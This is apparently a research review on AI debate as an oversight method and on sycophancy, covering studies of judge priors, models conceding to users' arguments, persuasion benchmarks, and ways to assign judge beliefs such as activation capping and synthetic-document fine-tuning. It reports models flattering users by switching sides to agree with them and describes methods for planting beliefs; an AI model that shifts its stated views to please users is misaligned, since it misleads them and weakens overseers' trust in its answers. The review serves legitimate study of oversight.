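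The second speaker's advantage may well arise because the judge gives more weight to an argument that nobody has answered, but the design can't fully establish this. Suppose Claude opens for "report the pupil" and o3 replies for "ignore it". In the return debate, the models swap sides and o3 opens, so o3 argues for "report" and Claude replies for "ignore". Each model has argued both sides and spoken in both positions, but "report" has come first both times. If the side that the judge preferred tended to come second, for example because "yes" usually opened and "no" was usually the easier answer, then part of the second speaker's advantage came from the side it argued. Separating the effects of side and speaking order would take four debates per question for each pair of models.

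Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judges' accuracy between sequential and simultaneous debates. This is consistent with the later result because a preference for the second speaker helps the judge when the correct answer comes second and hurts when it comes first, so much of the effect cancels in the average. Kenton and colleagues also used factual questions, which gave the judge more to base a decision on. Carro and colleagues used only simultaneous debates in their 2026 study of judges, and cite the earlier finding as the reason.

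### The debaters' opinion or the judge's?

The judge tended to choose the same side of a question, whichever models were arguing. The study measures this as the share of verdicts that went to the more successful side of each question, averaged over all questions. Some of that consistency is due to chance, because one side would usually win more often even if the judge chose at random.

| Protocol | Verdicts per question | Share for the more successful side | Share expected from coin tosses |
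|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

The figure for sequential debates also limits how often the result could have depended on which model was debating. If one model beats another from both sides of a question, each side gets one verdict. Only 14.1% of verdicts went to the less successful side, or about 1.7 of the 12 per question, so this can have happened in at most 28% of match-ups. In at least 72%, the same side won both debates, whichever model defended it.

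Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. One side of a question may also be easier to defend, as with the bribe. Either explanation affects the main result. If the debaters share the judge's opinion, their "aligned" side is also the one the judge already prefers, so it will win more often even if they argue both sides equally well.

Write $s$ for the advantage that side A has with this judge, for whatever reason, and $b$ for the advantage a debater gains by arguing for its own opinion. Leaving aside differences in skill, which roughly cancel when the models swap sides, the chance that A wins is

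$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{A wins}) = s + b\,(a_A - a_B)$$

where $a_A$ is 1 if the debater defending A favours A and 0 if it doesn't, and $a_B$ is the same for the debater defending B.

| Debaters' elicited priors | Defender of A | Defender of B | Advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both favour A | aligned | misaligned | $s + b$ |
| They disagree, and each defends its own side | aligned | aligned | $s$ |
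| They disagree, and each defends the other's side | misaligned | misaligned | $s$ |

When both debaters favour A, the results depend only on the sum of $s$ and $b$. A judge with a strong preference for A and debaters who argue equally well for both sides would produce the same verdicts as a neutral judge and debaters who argue better for the side they favour. More questions of this kind can't separate these two explanations, because "aligned" always means "defending A".

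Suppose instead that three of the four models favour reporting the pupil and one favours ignoring the cheating. Debates among the three give $s + b$, and their debates with the fourth give $s$. Subtracting the second from the first gives $b$ for the same question and the same judge. This is possible only for questions on which the models disagree.

Recording the judge's opinion beforehand would help, but it wouldn't be enough. If both debaters favour A, the judge starts out favouring B, and A still wins most of the time, then the judge's prior can't be the reason, but there may still be better arguments for A, whoever makes them.

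The judge's preference alone could produce a large gap. Suppose all four models favour the same side of every question, the judge prefers that side too, and the debaters' opinions don't affect how well they argue. At the 84.5% consistency from simultaneous debates, aligned debaters would win 84.5% of the time, a gap of about 295 Elo points. This is larger than the gap between o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

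The study can answer its own question only if the models disagreed on enough of the 145 questions, and the appendix suggests that they disagreed on few. Following Scherrer and colleagues, the researchers grouped the questions by the moral norm that the models had put first. They found 11 norms, such as "do not deceive" and "do your duty", and divided these into 34 subcategories according to the value that conflicted with the norm, for example breaking the law for one's own benefit or to keep a promise. This grouping works well if all four models put the same norm first, but a question on which two would take a bribe and two would refuse it doesn't belong under any single norm. For the questions from BeRDS, the researchers identified just one common criterion, a preference for science, innovation and technology.

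Anyone with the four models' recorded stances could count the divided questions exactly, without new debates. With the verdicts as well, they could estimate $b$ from those questions. The researchers refer readers to a public repository for their detailed test results. If there are only a handful of divided questions, the estimate will be too imprecise to settle the matter, and someone will have to choose new questions on which the models disagree.

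Models from different companies plausibly share these opinions. In Scherrer and colleagues' survey, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed closely on ambiguous moral scenarios, and the filter for stable answers probably removed many of the questions on which models would differ. A judge's opinions can also influence its ratings even when it is told to ignore them. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 27,756 arguments, varying the stance in a controlled way, and had models rate the persuasiveness of arguments from this set. A bare assertion that agreed with the judge's training scored higher than a well-made argument against it, even when the prompt told the judge to consider only the rhetoric. Inflated ratings for claims that fit the judge's beliefs made up 88% of the failures they analysed, and the bias also appeared when models judged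 debates.

### Misaligned arguments got better marks

Carro and colleagues also had a separate model, GPT-5-chat, compare individual arguments. For each question and each debater, they drew three arguments for the side the model favoured, one from each round, and three for the other side. For each pair of arguments, GPT-5-chat picked which was more relevant, which was clearer, which had better evidence, and which was less attacking. They didn't give GPT-5-chat the debater's identity or prior.

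GPT-5-chat preferred misaligned arguments, those a model made against its own stance, on relevance, clarity and evidence in both kinds of debate and in consultancies, with p-values below 0.0001. On the last criterion, it judged the misaligned argument less attacking in 46.4% of comparisons (807 of 1,740, from 145 questions, four models and three pairs each), so models were slightly more aggressive when arguing against their own stance.

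So the arguments that lost more debates got better marks. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes mental effort and leads people to tell longer, more elaborate stories, which a judge may mistake for quality. They doubt how far this applies to language models. Each turn also had a word limit, so any difference in length must have been modest.

A simpler explanation is that a debater on the less popular side has more to explain. A debater who opposes taking a bribe can rely on a well-known rule, while one who defends it has to give reasons and examples and answer the obvious objection. This would raise the defender's marks for evidence and how much it attacks, even if the model had no opinion.

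The prompts may also have contributed. The published debate prompts give the debaters the description of the judge, but the judge's own instructions don't mention it. If that description conflicted with a model's prior, the model was writing its aligned arguments for a hostile reader and its misaligned arguments for a sympathetic one, although the judge who decided the debate was neither hostile nor sympathetic.

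GPT-5-chat gave the marks and a different model gave the verdicts, so the contrast may only reflect different standards. If one model had given both, the contrast would be strong evidence that something other than the quality of the arguments decides the debates, and the judge's prior would be the obvious candidate. The contrast also shows that a judge doesn't always favour the side it agrees with. If GPT-5-chat shared the debaters' opinions, the bias that Zahraei and colleagues describe should have raised its marks for the aligned arguments, but the opposite happened. Choosing between two arguments on a narrow criterion may leave less room for that bias than scoring a single argument for persuasiveness.

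### Is it harder to argue for what one doesn't believe?

Carro and colleagues say their results support the premise of debate that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. They recommend telling human judges that debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, so that the judges can give better feedback in training. That advice would be risky if the debaters' advantage came from judges already sharing their view, because judges who took persuasiveness as a sign of sincerity would then trust the debaters who agreed with them.

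The researchers acknowledge several limitations. All the judges were language models, although debate is meant to help people supervise AI, and a judge's own beliefs matter a great deal on subjective questions. They call their method of measuring the debaters' beliefs "relatively weak". The judge was also not much less capable than the debaters. Earlier experiments created a gap by giving only the debaters access to a source text, but moral dilemmas have no obvious equivalent. Without an answer key, the researchers couldn't measure whether debate made the judge more accurate. It is unclear whether much more capable models would show the same patterns.

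Carro and colleagues propose measuring judges' prior beliefs as a next step. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) had already done this for factual claims, and they did it themselves in their 2026 study.

Models could argue better for the side they favour for reasons that have little to do with lying. Developers train models to be honest and to avoid endorsing harm, so a model may defend the bribe weakly because of what it would have to write, whatever its opinion. Its arguments would then be weaker on the side it rejects. The divided questions would help here too, because at least one model accepts each side without pressure.

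### Can the choice of side replace the opinion question?

Asking a model which side it wants to defend is quicker than recording its stance over many runs and wordings. Kenton and colleagues are usually cited as the precedent for this approach. Carro and colleagues say that study let a debater choose its stance, and argue that this choice doesn't necessarily indicate belief.

Kenton and colleagues assigned each debater an answer rather than letting it choose one. To create open debates, they took debates they had already run and looked up which answer the same model gave when asked the question directly. The debater defending that answer became the "protagonist". They created open consultancies in the same way, keeping only those in which the consultant defended the model's own answer. The "chosen" side is therefore a prior measured by asking the model a direct question once, in one wording,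 and the questions were factual, such as science and mathematics problems.

Judges agreed with the consultant's answer at least as often as with the protagonist's, probably because nobody contradicted the consultant. When the model's own answer was wrong, judges noticed much more often in open debates than in open consultancies. A debater can therefore argue quite effectively against its model's own answer when that answer is wrong. When the model's answer was right, judges were somewhat less accurate in open debates than in open consultancies.

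The results also provide slight evidence of an advantage for aligned arguments. When a consultant defended a wrong answer, judges accepted it more often in open consultancies, where the model had given that answer itself, than in ordinary ones, where it was often arguing against its own correct answer. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the questions that a strong model gets wrong being harder than average. On a hard question, a judge may also make the same mistake as the consultant and need little persuading, just as a judge who already shared the consultant's moral view might.

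The open debates run by Kenton and colleagues can't show whether debaters argue better for the side they favour, because both debaters were the same model, Gemini Pro 1.5, and so had the same prior on every question. Knowing the correct answers helps a little. The model's own answer was correct on 88% of the questions that came with a source text, 84% of those without one, and 71% of those with images. On the remaining questions, the debater defending the model's answer was on the wrong side, so any advantage from being right and any advantage from arguing for the model's own view would go to opposite debaters. In another experiment, with five debaters of varying strength, Kenton and colleagues found that all of them had higher Elo ratings when they defended the correct answer. As long as models mostly favour correct answers, that gap also includes any advantage from arguing for their own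 view.

In the 2025 study, models that were told nothing about the judge almost always chose the side they had favoured when asked directly. This suggests that, on contested questions, a model's choice of side can stand in for its stated opinion if the prompt doesn't describe the judge. When the prompt gave the judge a persona, the models often didn't choose the side they had favoured, so a researcher who needs a baseline has to ask before describing any audience. The agreement without a persona may also be limited to questions like those tested, which the researchers had selected for stable answers. On the 155 they discarded, a model that changes its stance when someone rewords the question may well change it again when asked to pick a side.

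## How far do arguments move a model from its starting position?

A model might say that a teacher should report a pupil for cheating, and a user might then argue for leniency. If the model changes its answer, it may have found the argument convincing, or it may have agreed because the user seemed to want it to.

### Asking for an opinion and arguing without asking

Nogueira and colleagues built LLM-BIAS-BENCH to compare what models say when asked for their opinion with how they respond when a user simply argues. They ran it on 13 models and 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese. Fifteen topics concern values and politics, such as euthanasia and the death penalty, and eleven concern Brazil's economy. Six are philosophical, and six have a scientific answer, such as whether vaccines are safe.

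Each topic is a claim, for example that Brazil should decriminalise abortion. Claude Opus 4.6 plays a user who agrees with the claim, disagrees with it or is undecided, and talks to the tested model for five turns. In half the conversations, the user asks for the model's opinion and presses harder each turn, demanding by the third turn that it pick a side. In the other half, the user must not ask what the model thinks. A user with a view argues for it with facts, examples and comparisons with other countries, while an undecided user explores both sides and presses the model to weigh them.

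The tested model sees an ordinary chat with no hint that it is a test. Each model has 228 conversations, one for every combination of three users, two kinds of conversation and 38 topics. Another model, Qwen3.5-397B, then reads each conversation and labels the final reply as agree, disagree, neutral or refusal.

### One claim and three users

Opus 4.6 was also tested. When a supporter of decriminalisation asked for its opinion on abortion, it first called the topic complex and mentioned substantial arguments on several sides. By the fourth turn, it said the evidence favoured decriminalisation from a public-health perspective. In the other kind of conversation, the supporter argued without asking for the model's opinion. By the fourth turn, the model replied, "You've built a substantially strong argument", and said it would stop playing devil's advocate. The judge labelled both conversations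 "agree".

Since the model may have favoured decriminalisation all along, Nogueira and colleagues combine the labels from the three users' conversations into one of nine classes. For a model that agreed with the supporter, the outcomes include these:

| With the undecided user | With the supporter | With the opponent | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| agree | agree | agree | agree |
| neutral | agree | agree | leaning agree |
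| agree | agree | disagree | sycophant |
| neutral | agree | disagree | sycophant |
| neutral | agree | neutral | inconsistent |

"Disagree" and "leaning disagree" are defined the same way for the other side. A model counts as neutral only if it is neutral with all three users, and as refusing only if it refuses all three. It counts as contrarian if it disagrees with the supporter and agrees with the opponent. Every other combination counts as inconsistent.

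Two of the models in the table count as sycophants, although they behaved differently. One favoured decriminalisation with the undecided user and changed its position only with the user who opposed it. The other took no side with the undecided user and agreed with each partisan user. Both fall in the same class because the classification depends only on the conversations with the two partisan users.

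When users argued, 340 of the 494 combinations of model and topic were sycophantic. In most of these, at least 284, the model took a side when the user was undecided and abandoned it when a user argued the opposite. The figure is a minimum because the model took no side with the undecided user in 56 of the 494 combinations, and all 56 could be among the sycophantic ones.

In a sample that the judge labelled turn by turn, models took a side in only 8% of their first replies to an undecided user who didn't ask for their opinion. They usually settled on a side only after discussing the arguments for several turns, so the side they settled on is not quite an elicited prior.

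### How often did models give way?

The table gives the percentage of topics on which each model was sycophantic or kept a side (agree, disagree or leaning either way), first when users asked for its opinion and then when they argued. The last column shows how often a model's class differed between asking and arguing.

| Model | Sycophantic, asked | Sycophantic, argued | Kept a side, asked | Kept a side, argued | Class differed |
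|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3 | 7.9 | 50.0 | 60.5 | 74 |
| Kimi K2 | 31.6 | 23.7 | 55.3 | 60.5 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7 | 36.8 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 45 |
| Grok 4.2 | 44.7 | 63.2 | 44.7 | 26.3 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 52.6 | 65.8 | 47.4 | 28.9 | 37 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3 | 76.3 | 39.5 | 21.1 | 39 |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 50.0 | 78.9 | 47.4 | 18.4 | 45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1 | 86.8 | 31.6 | 10.5 | 74 |
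| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 60.5 | 86.8 | 23.7 | 10.5 | 37 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 78.9 | 89.5 | 21.1 | 10.5 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 65.8 | 92.1 | 31.6 | 5.3 | 32 |
| Sabiá-4 | 60.5 | 92.1 | 39.5 | 7.9 | 34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.2 | 94.7 | 21.1 | 2.6 | 63 |

The median sycophancy rate was 50% under direct questioning and 79% when users argued. The paper describes this as a two- to threefold increase, but the medians differ by a factor of about 1.6. Chance alone can't explain the result, because models that agreed and disagreed at random would be contrarian as often as sycophantic, and ten of the 13 models were never contrarian when users argued.

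Some of the increase in sycophancy comes from models losing opinions they had stated when asked, but some comes from topics on which they had no clear pattern until users argued. Gemini 3.1 Pro was inconsistent on 44.7% of topics under direct questioning and on 2.6% under argument, a change that accounts for about two-thirds of its rise in sycophancy.

Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted users' arguments best. Kimi K2 was the only model that became less sycophantic when users argued. Haiku 4.5 sided against both partisan users, or stayed neutral with all three, on 21.1% of topics. Nogueira and colleagues take this as evidence that training determines how easily users can sway a model, though they didn't compare training methods.

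The last column, which the researchers call divergence, ranges from 24% to 74%. A model can have a low figure without having stable opinions. Mistral Large 3 has the lowest because it was sycophantic either way. Haiku 4.5 ties for the highest, although it was sycophantic on only three topics when users argued, so most of its changes must have been of another kind. Some divergence is due to chance. When the researchers ran 148 conversations twice with identical settings, 79.1% received the same label both times. At that rate, at least one of the three labels behind a class would change about half the time if the conversations were simply repeated.

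In the turn-by-turn labels, models' replies under direct questioning matched the partisan user's side in 22% of conversations on the first turn and 71% on the fifth. When the user argued instead, the share rose from 41% to 78%. But a model that avoided the question at first and then stated a fixed opinion would also match about half of these users, so only the part above 50% is evidence of influence.

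### Is conceding an argument the same as changing one's mind?

All these figures depend on the judge model. To check the judge, Nogueira and colleagues had four models label the same 300 final replies. All four agreed on 70.3%, and at least three agreed on 91.3%. Grok 4.2 labeled 21% of the replies neutral, compared with 10–13% for the others. When instructed to reason before choosing a label, Qwen3.5 gave the same label as before in 275 of 299 cases.

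The labels are therefore fairly reproducible, but none of these checks compared them with human judgements. All the judges were also instructed to infer a model's opinion from whether it concedes, resists or stays balanced, because models seldom state one unprompted. This instruction is questionable because a person can call an argument strong and still reject its conclusion. If a judge counts such concessions as agreement, it will report more sycophancy in arguments than in direct questioning, where it has an explicit answer.

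*To Manipulate or Not* (Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil, 2026) measured concessions and opinions separately in 480 debates of 20 rounds each between pairs of models. The Discussant had no assigned view. The Opponent had to argue that climate change is mainly caused by people, argue that it is mainly natural, or approach the question neutrally. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite filled the two roles in all four combinations. The question has a scientific answer, so the results are more informative about the method than about contested opinions.

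Both models rated the original statement from 0 to 6 before the debate and after every round, in a request separate from the dialogue. In the dialogue itself, they had to accept, reject or ignore each other's arguments. The researchers used these responses to calculate a second score, which started at the model's first rating and moved one point towards the other model's score with every acceptance and one point away with every rejection.

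The two scores matched only about a third of the time. Discussants accepted 90.4% of the arguments, but their average rating moved by only 0.41 points. This is partly due to the design, since many of the arguments supported what the Discussant already thought and the one-point steps are arbitrary. Still, anyone who inferred the Discussants' opinions from the acceptances alone would often have been wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about labels based on concessions.

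The ratings also show how misleading it can be to record only the target's opinion. In this table, a positive shift is towards human causes:

| Discussant | Opponent | Discussant's shift | Opponent's shift | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna | −0.11 | +1.23 | 1.47 | 0.21 |
| Gemini | Gemini | −0.63 | +0.07 | 1.85 | 1.60 |
| Luna | Gemini | +0.03 | −0.79 | 2.20 | 3.03 |
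| Gemini | Luna | −0.93 | +1.16 | 1.63 | 2.33 |

When two copies of Luna debated, the gap between them almost closed because the persuader moved. When a Gemini Discussant faced a Luna Opponent, they moved in opposite directions and ended further apart. Telling the Opponent to manipulate and persuade had no reliable effect on the gap in any pairing.

Only part of the Discussants' movement was a response to the opposing case. Their average rating fell from 5.33 to 4.81 when Opponents argued for natural causes, but it also fell from 5.28 to 5.02 when Opponents argued for human causes, the side the Discussants already held. So about half of the first drop would probably have happened without the opposing case, possibly because ratings that start near the top of a scale have more room to fall than to rise.

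A model that can see its earlier answers may repeat them to stay consistent. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) avoided this by leaving their checks of the model's answers out of the dialogue it saw afterwards. They asked each multiple-choice question before any persuasion and again after each of three persuasive messages. They also recorded the normalised probability of the chosen letter as a measure of confidence, so a drop from 95% to 60% counts as movement even if the answer stays the same. The first message had the largest effect, and later ones added less. The questions had correct answers, but the procedure would work for contested ones too.

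### Does a better arguer move models further?

Nogueira and colleagues tested whether the quality of the arguer matters by having three models of different strength play the user: Opus 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and Sabiazinho-4, a small Brazilian model. They ran the test separately for targets with and without an existing side.

The first test used the 55 combinations of model and topic in which the target had stayed neutral with an undecided user who didn't ask for its opinion. Each arguer tried to persuade it of each position once, which made 110 conversations. The second test used a sample of 200 of the 438 combinations in which the target had taken a side, and each arguer defended the opposite side.

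| Arguer | Neutral targets won over | Committed targets reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 83.6% | 71.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 59.3% |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 77.3% | 58.6% |

The difference between the strongest and the weakest arguer was 6.3 points for neutral targets and 12.4 for committed ones. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that almost any arguer can persuade a neutral target, but changing an existing opinion takes good arguments. Results for some easily moved targets fit this well. For example, Opus 4.6 reversed Mistral Large 3's position in 94% of conversations, while Haiku 4.5 did so in only 61%. But the most resistant targets (Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2) changed position in only 6–27% of conversations, whoever argued.

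The evidence for the second half of the conclusion is decent, because Opus's lead over Sabiazinho-4 on committed targets is larger than chance would usually produce. But Haiku 4.5 and Sabiazinho-4 did equally well on those targets, so the result depends entirely on Opus. It is less certain that strength matters *more* with committed targets. The two gaps differ by about 6 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 7 if we treat the conversations as independent.

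An experiment that uses only neutral targets is a poor way to compare persuaders. If every persuader wins about 80% of the time against them, a test of two persuaders will probably find no difference, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that their arguments are equally good. Discarding the questions on which the target has a clear baseline removes the cases most likely to reveal a difference. A researcher can keep both kinds of target and report the results separately, as Nogueira and colleagues did.

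### Arguments without a user to please

In LLM-BIAS-BENCH, the user who argues for a side also declares that side from the start, so the model might be responding to the argument or to the user's stated opinion. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) removed the user's opinion in *MILLSTONE*. They took 107 controversial issues and about 1,000 human-written arguments from ProCon, a website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica. They had a model reword the questions neutrally, then asked nine models to choose a side, first without arguments and then with arguments in the prompt. The arguments were all for one side, split three to one, or evenly balanced.

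Each baseline came from six wordings of the question, each run 15 times, which is far more than in most persuasion experiments. For 38.6% of model-issue pairs, at least 95% of the baseline answers were on the same side. Every model tested on the full set agreed in every run that AI is beneficial for society.

Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It favoured removal every time after reading only arguments for removal, and opposed it in 97.2% of runs after reading only arguments against. Llama 3.1 405B always opposed the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance reform of 2010, when given only arguments against it. When a single argument in favour was added, its opposition fell to 6.7%. Someone who simply counted arguments would not behave this way. The model may have already leaned towards the law, so that one argument in favour was enough to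 sway it.

Triedman and Shmatikov summarise such changes in an open-mindedness score. In their worked example, it is

$$OM = \frac{100}{9} \sum_c w_c \, |p_c - p_0| \, f_c$$

where $p_0$ is the share of "pro" answers at baseline, $p_c$ is the share under argument condition $c$, and $f_c$ is 1 if the majority changes sides and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_c$ is 1 for one-sided arguments, 2 for a three-to-one mix and 3 for a balanced one. With two one-sided conditions, two three-to-one conditions and one balanced one, the weights add up to 9. If a model goes from 67% "pro" to 14% when three of four arguments are against, this adds $2 \times 0.53 = 1.06$ to the sum, or 11.8 points.

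The five models tested on all issues scored between 5.2 and 7.1 out of 100. The scores are low partly because arguments for the side a model already holds can't make it change sides. The score also doesn't measure good judgement. A model that always answers "pro" at baseline would score 33 if it switched completely when most of the arguments were against, and not otherwise. It would also score 33 if it switched completely only when the arguments were balanced, even though it would then have little reason to switch.

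The comparison is harder for Claude Opus 4 because it often declined to choose at baseline, for example in 83.3% of runs on gun control. It stopped refusing when the prompt contained any arguments, even balanced ones. On such issues, the model may have already had the stance it gives after the arguments but withheld it at baseline.

In *Bias in the Mirror*, Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2025) had models supply the arguments. They used the statements from the Political Compass Test and added some about misinformation and some nonsensical ones, such as that drawing circles is healthier than drawing triangles. A model rated its agreement with each statement from −10 to 10. Two other copies of the model then debated the statement for four turns, one for it and one against, and a neutral copy rated the statement after reading the debate. In debates they call "biased", the researchers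 told the copy defending the model's original opinion to argue badly, with hesitations and faulty logic.

| Model, in English | Spread over repeated answers | Shift after rewording | Shift after fair debate | Shift after biased debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.09 | 2.49 | 3.39 |
| Mistral Large | 1.30 | 0.50 | 1.85 | 4.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.48 | 1.99 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 3.45 | 3.60 |
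| Smallest Llama 3.1 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 8.82 | 8.91 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 0.09 | 0.62 | 1.72 | 2.57 |
| Jais 13B | 0.00 | 0.09 | 5.56 | 4.78 |

The first two columns show how much the ratings vary without any debate. Qwen2 72B's ratings moved less after debates than they varied without one, so the debates had no visible effect on it. Mistral Large's ratings moved much further when its own side argued badly, so the quality of the arguments seems to have mattered. Argument quality made no difference for the smallest Llama. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may react differently.

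A fair debate between two copies of a model contains few arguments that a third copy couldn't have produced itself. The third copy could still reasonably change its position, because writing out the considerations can change a conclusion. But the published prompts always give the last word to the side that agrees with the statement, so a model that favours the last speaker would move towards agreement whatever the arguments were.

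Rennard and colleagues also showed 20 people debates on 16 of the statements. People's ratings changed little on religion, race and the economy, and more on misinformation and nonsense. No one changed their rating on abortion rights by even one point.

### Convinced, or only agreeable?

The best evidence for calling the movement sycophancy is that most models in LLM-BIAS-BENCH ended up on both sides of the same claim, depending on the user. Common arguments about abortion or the death penalty surely appear many times in the models' training data. Anyone who has already weighed an argument has little reason to change position on hearing it again, as the 20 people on abortion rights illustrate. Nogueira and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kim and Khashabi (2025), in which models changed their evaluations when a user pushed back, even though they judged the same two arguments correctly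 side by side. The pushback seems unlikely to have contained new information.

On the other hand, each conversation presents only one partisan case, so a model may well reach opposite conclusions in different conversations without flattering anyone. The models in Triedman and Shmatikov's experiment moved in much the same way even though they had no stated opinion to mirror. Opus 4.6's advantage over weaker arguers also fits the idea that models respond to an argument's content, because pure deference to the user wouldn't require a good argument.

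*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* develops the second reading furthest, though only for factual questions. In its experiments, four recent models answered questions after the prompt endorsed a wrong option. The models followed a source more often when its stated past accuracy was higher. They followed a mistaken user about equally often whether the prompt said that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. If they were agreeing to please the user, they should have done so less often when the user would not see the answer. However, both versions of the prompt also said that only factual correctness would count towards the score, which may have removed the incentive to please. The models also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, so the user's identity had some effect.

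Bayes' rule makes the distinction precise for questions that have a probability. It says how far a piece of evidence should move someone:

$$\frac{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{evidence})}{P(\text{not claim} \mid \text{evidence})} = \frac{P(\text{claim})}{P(\text{not claim})} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{not claim})}$$

Suppose a model gives a forecast about AGI a 30% chance and then reads evidence that is twice as likely if the forecast is right as if it is wrong. Its odds should go from 3:7 to 6:7, a probability of 46%. If a user who believes the forecast presents the same evidence and the model answers 70%, it has moved too far, unless the user's belief is itself good evidence. *BASIL* (2025) uses this idea in two measures that don't require knowing the right answer. One measures sycophancy after allowing for a rational response to the evidence.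 The other measures how far sycophancy pulls a model away from the update that Bayes' rule prescribes.

Nobody can say how far an argument for leniency should move the model in the case of the teacher and the cheating pupil, but a researcher can still vary the argument and the user's opinion separately. The model could answer the question with nothing added, after an essay for leniency, after a user favours leniency without giving reasons, and after both. It would be more revealing to have a user who wants to report the pupil ask the model to consider the essay. A shift towards leniency would then be a response to the argument, while a shift towards reporting would be a response to the user.

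Such a test could also show whether a model that resists is discerning or stubborn. In the experiments on factual questions, half of the suggested answers were correct answers that the model had initially missed. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. With a credible source, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was less sycophantic, but it also rejected most of the suggestions it had good reason to accept. Instructions against sycophancy made models less likely to adopt both users' suggestions and those with a credible source. Disabling a small set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models also made those models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Kimi K2 and Haiku 4.5 kept their positions in Nogueira and colleagues' conversations, but it is unknown whether a good argument would have changed them.

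## Can a starting belief be assigned instead of measured?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a debate can persuade a judge model whose starting view is that the teacher should ignore the cheating. If every available model answers in neutral runs that the teacher should report the pupil, there is no such judge to test. The researcher can still assign the lenient view, rather than elicit it as a prior, by instructing a model to hold it or altering a model until it gives that answer.

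Assigning starting beliefs makes it easy to balance an experiment, because half the judges can start on each side of every question and the same model can start on either side. This would have helped with the 2025 debates, where the debaters and the judge may have shared many opinions. But the model may only be following an instruction or playing a part, in which case its reactions to arguments would be weak evidence of how it would revise an opinion of its own.

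### Ways to assign a belief

The easiest way to assign a belief is to describe it in the system prompt, the text that a developer puts before the conversation. The description can give just the belief, or a whole persona with an age, an education and a political leaning. This works on closed models, and the researcher can assign each side equally often. But a persona changes more than the belief. For example, a model playing an elderly conservative may also weigh sources differently from the same model playing a young progressive.

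A list of beliefs, each with a strength rating, gives finer control because the researcher can assign the same belief weakly to one copy of a model and strongly to another. But people don't hold their beliefs as a list of ratings, and "strength 4" has no defined meaning for a model.

Researchers with access to the weights can intervene on the activations. In activation capping, they first find a direction $v$ that separates the model's activations when it plays a persona from those when it answers normally. Then they keep the activations $h$ at certain layers from falling below a minimum $\tau$ in that direction:

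$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how far the activations point towards the persona, and $v$ has length 1. If $\tau$ is 5 and the activations score 3, the software adds $2v$ and the score becomes 5. If they already score 6, nothing changes. This lets a researcher push copies of one model in opposite directions without instructions in the prompt. But no ordinary conversation would put the model in this state, and the model may lose some of its knowledge.

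Synthetic-document fine-tuning assigns a belief by changing the model's weights. One model writes a large number of news articles, textbook passages and similar texts that treat a claim as true, and the researchers train the target model on them. This is closest to how models normally acquire what they know, and nothing in the prompt shows that the belief was assigned. But if each model is given only one belief, assigning both sides of 100 questions would take 200 training runs. The training may also change the model in other ways.

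### Judges with true and false starting beliefs

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro and colleagues wrote questions about ten technologies, including supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. These questions have correct answers, so the study could measure accuracy, but its results may not hold for moral or political questions.

Each technology has a true and a false general statement. For supersonic aircraft, the false one is that nobody has managed to build one that works reliably. Each technology also has ten pairs of specific statements. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market, and the false one is that the government funded exploratory research and gave up because such flights weren't viable. A judge who accepts the false general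 statement should lean towards the false specific one. The researchers call judges with the true general belief "grounded" and those with the false one "erroneous".

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, and the judges answered the specific question before and after.

The researchers measured the human judges' general beliefs rather than assigning them. They asked participants which general statement they accepted, and where one group was too large, they removed some of its members at random. Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple tests). Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched from right to wrong. Consultancy left accuracy about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after (p = 1.0), but raised average confidence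 from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The improvement after debate is encouraging, but 57.6% accuracy is not reliably better than guessing in a group of this size. The erroneous judges' accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, but some of them may have given up a wrong answer and guessed. Guessing wouldn't explain the grounded judges' rise from 61.7% to 70.2%, though neither group's change was statistically significant on its own.

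The researchers used a different approach for models because the models could already answer most of the questions correctly, which left few mistaken judges to correct. They told each model in the system prompt that it was a judge with a particular general belief and should answer from that perspective throughout.

### Did the assigned belief show before the debate?

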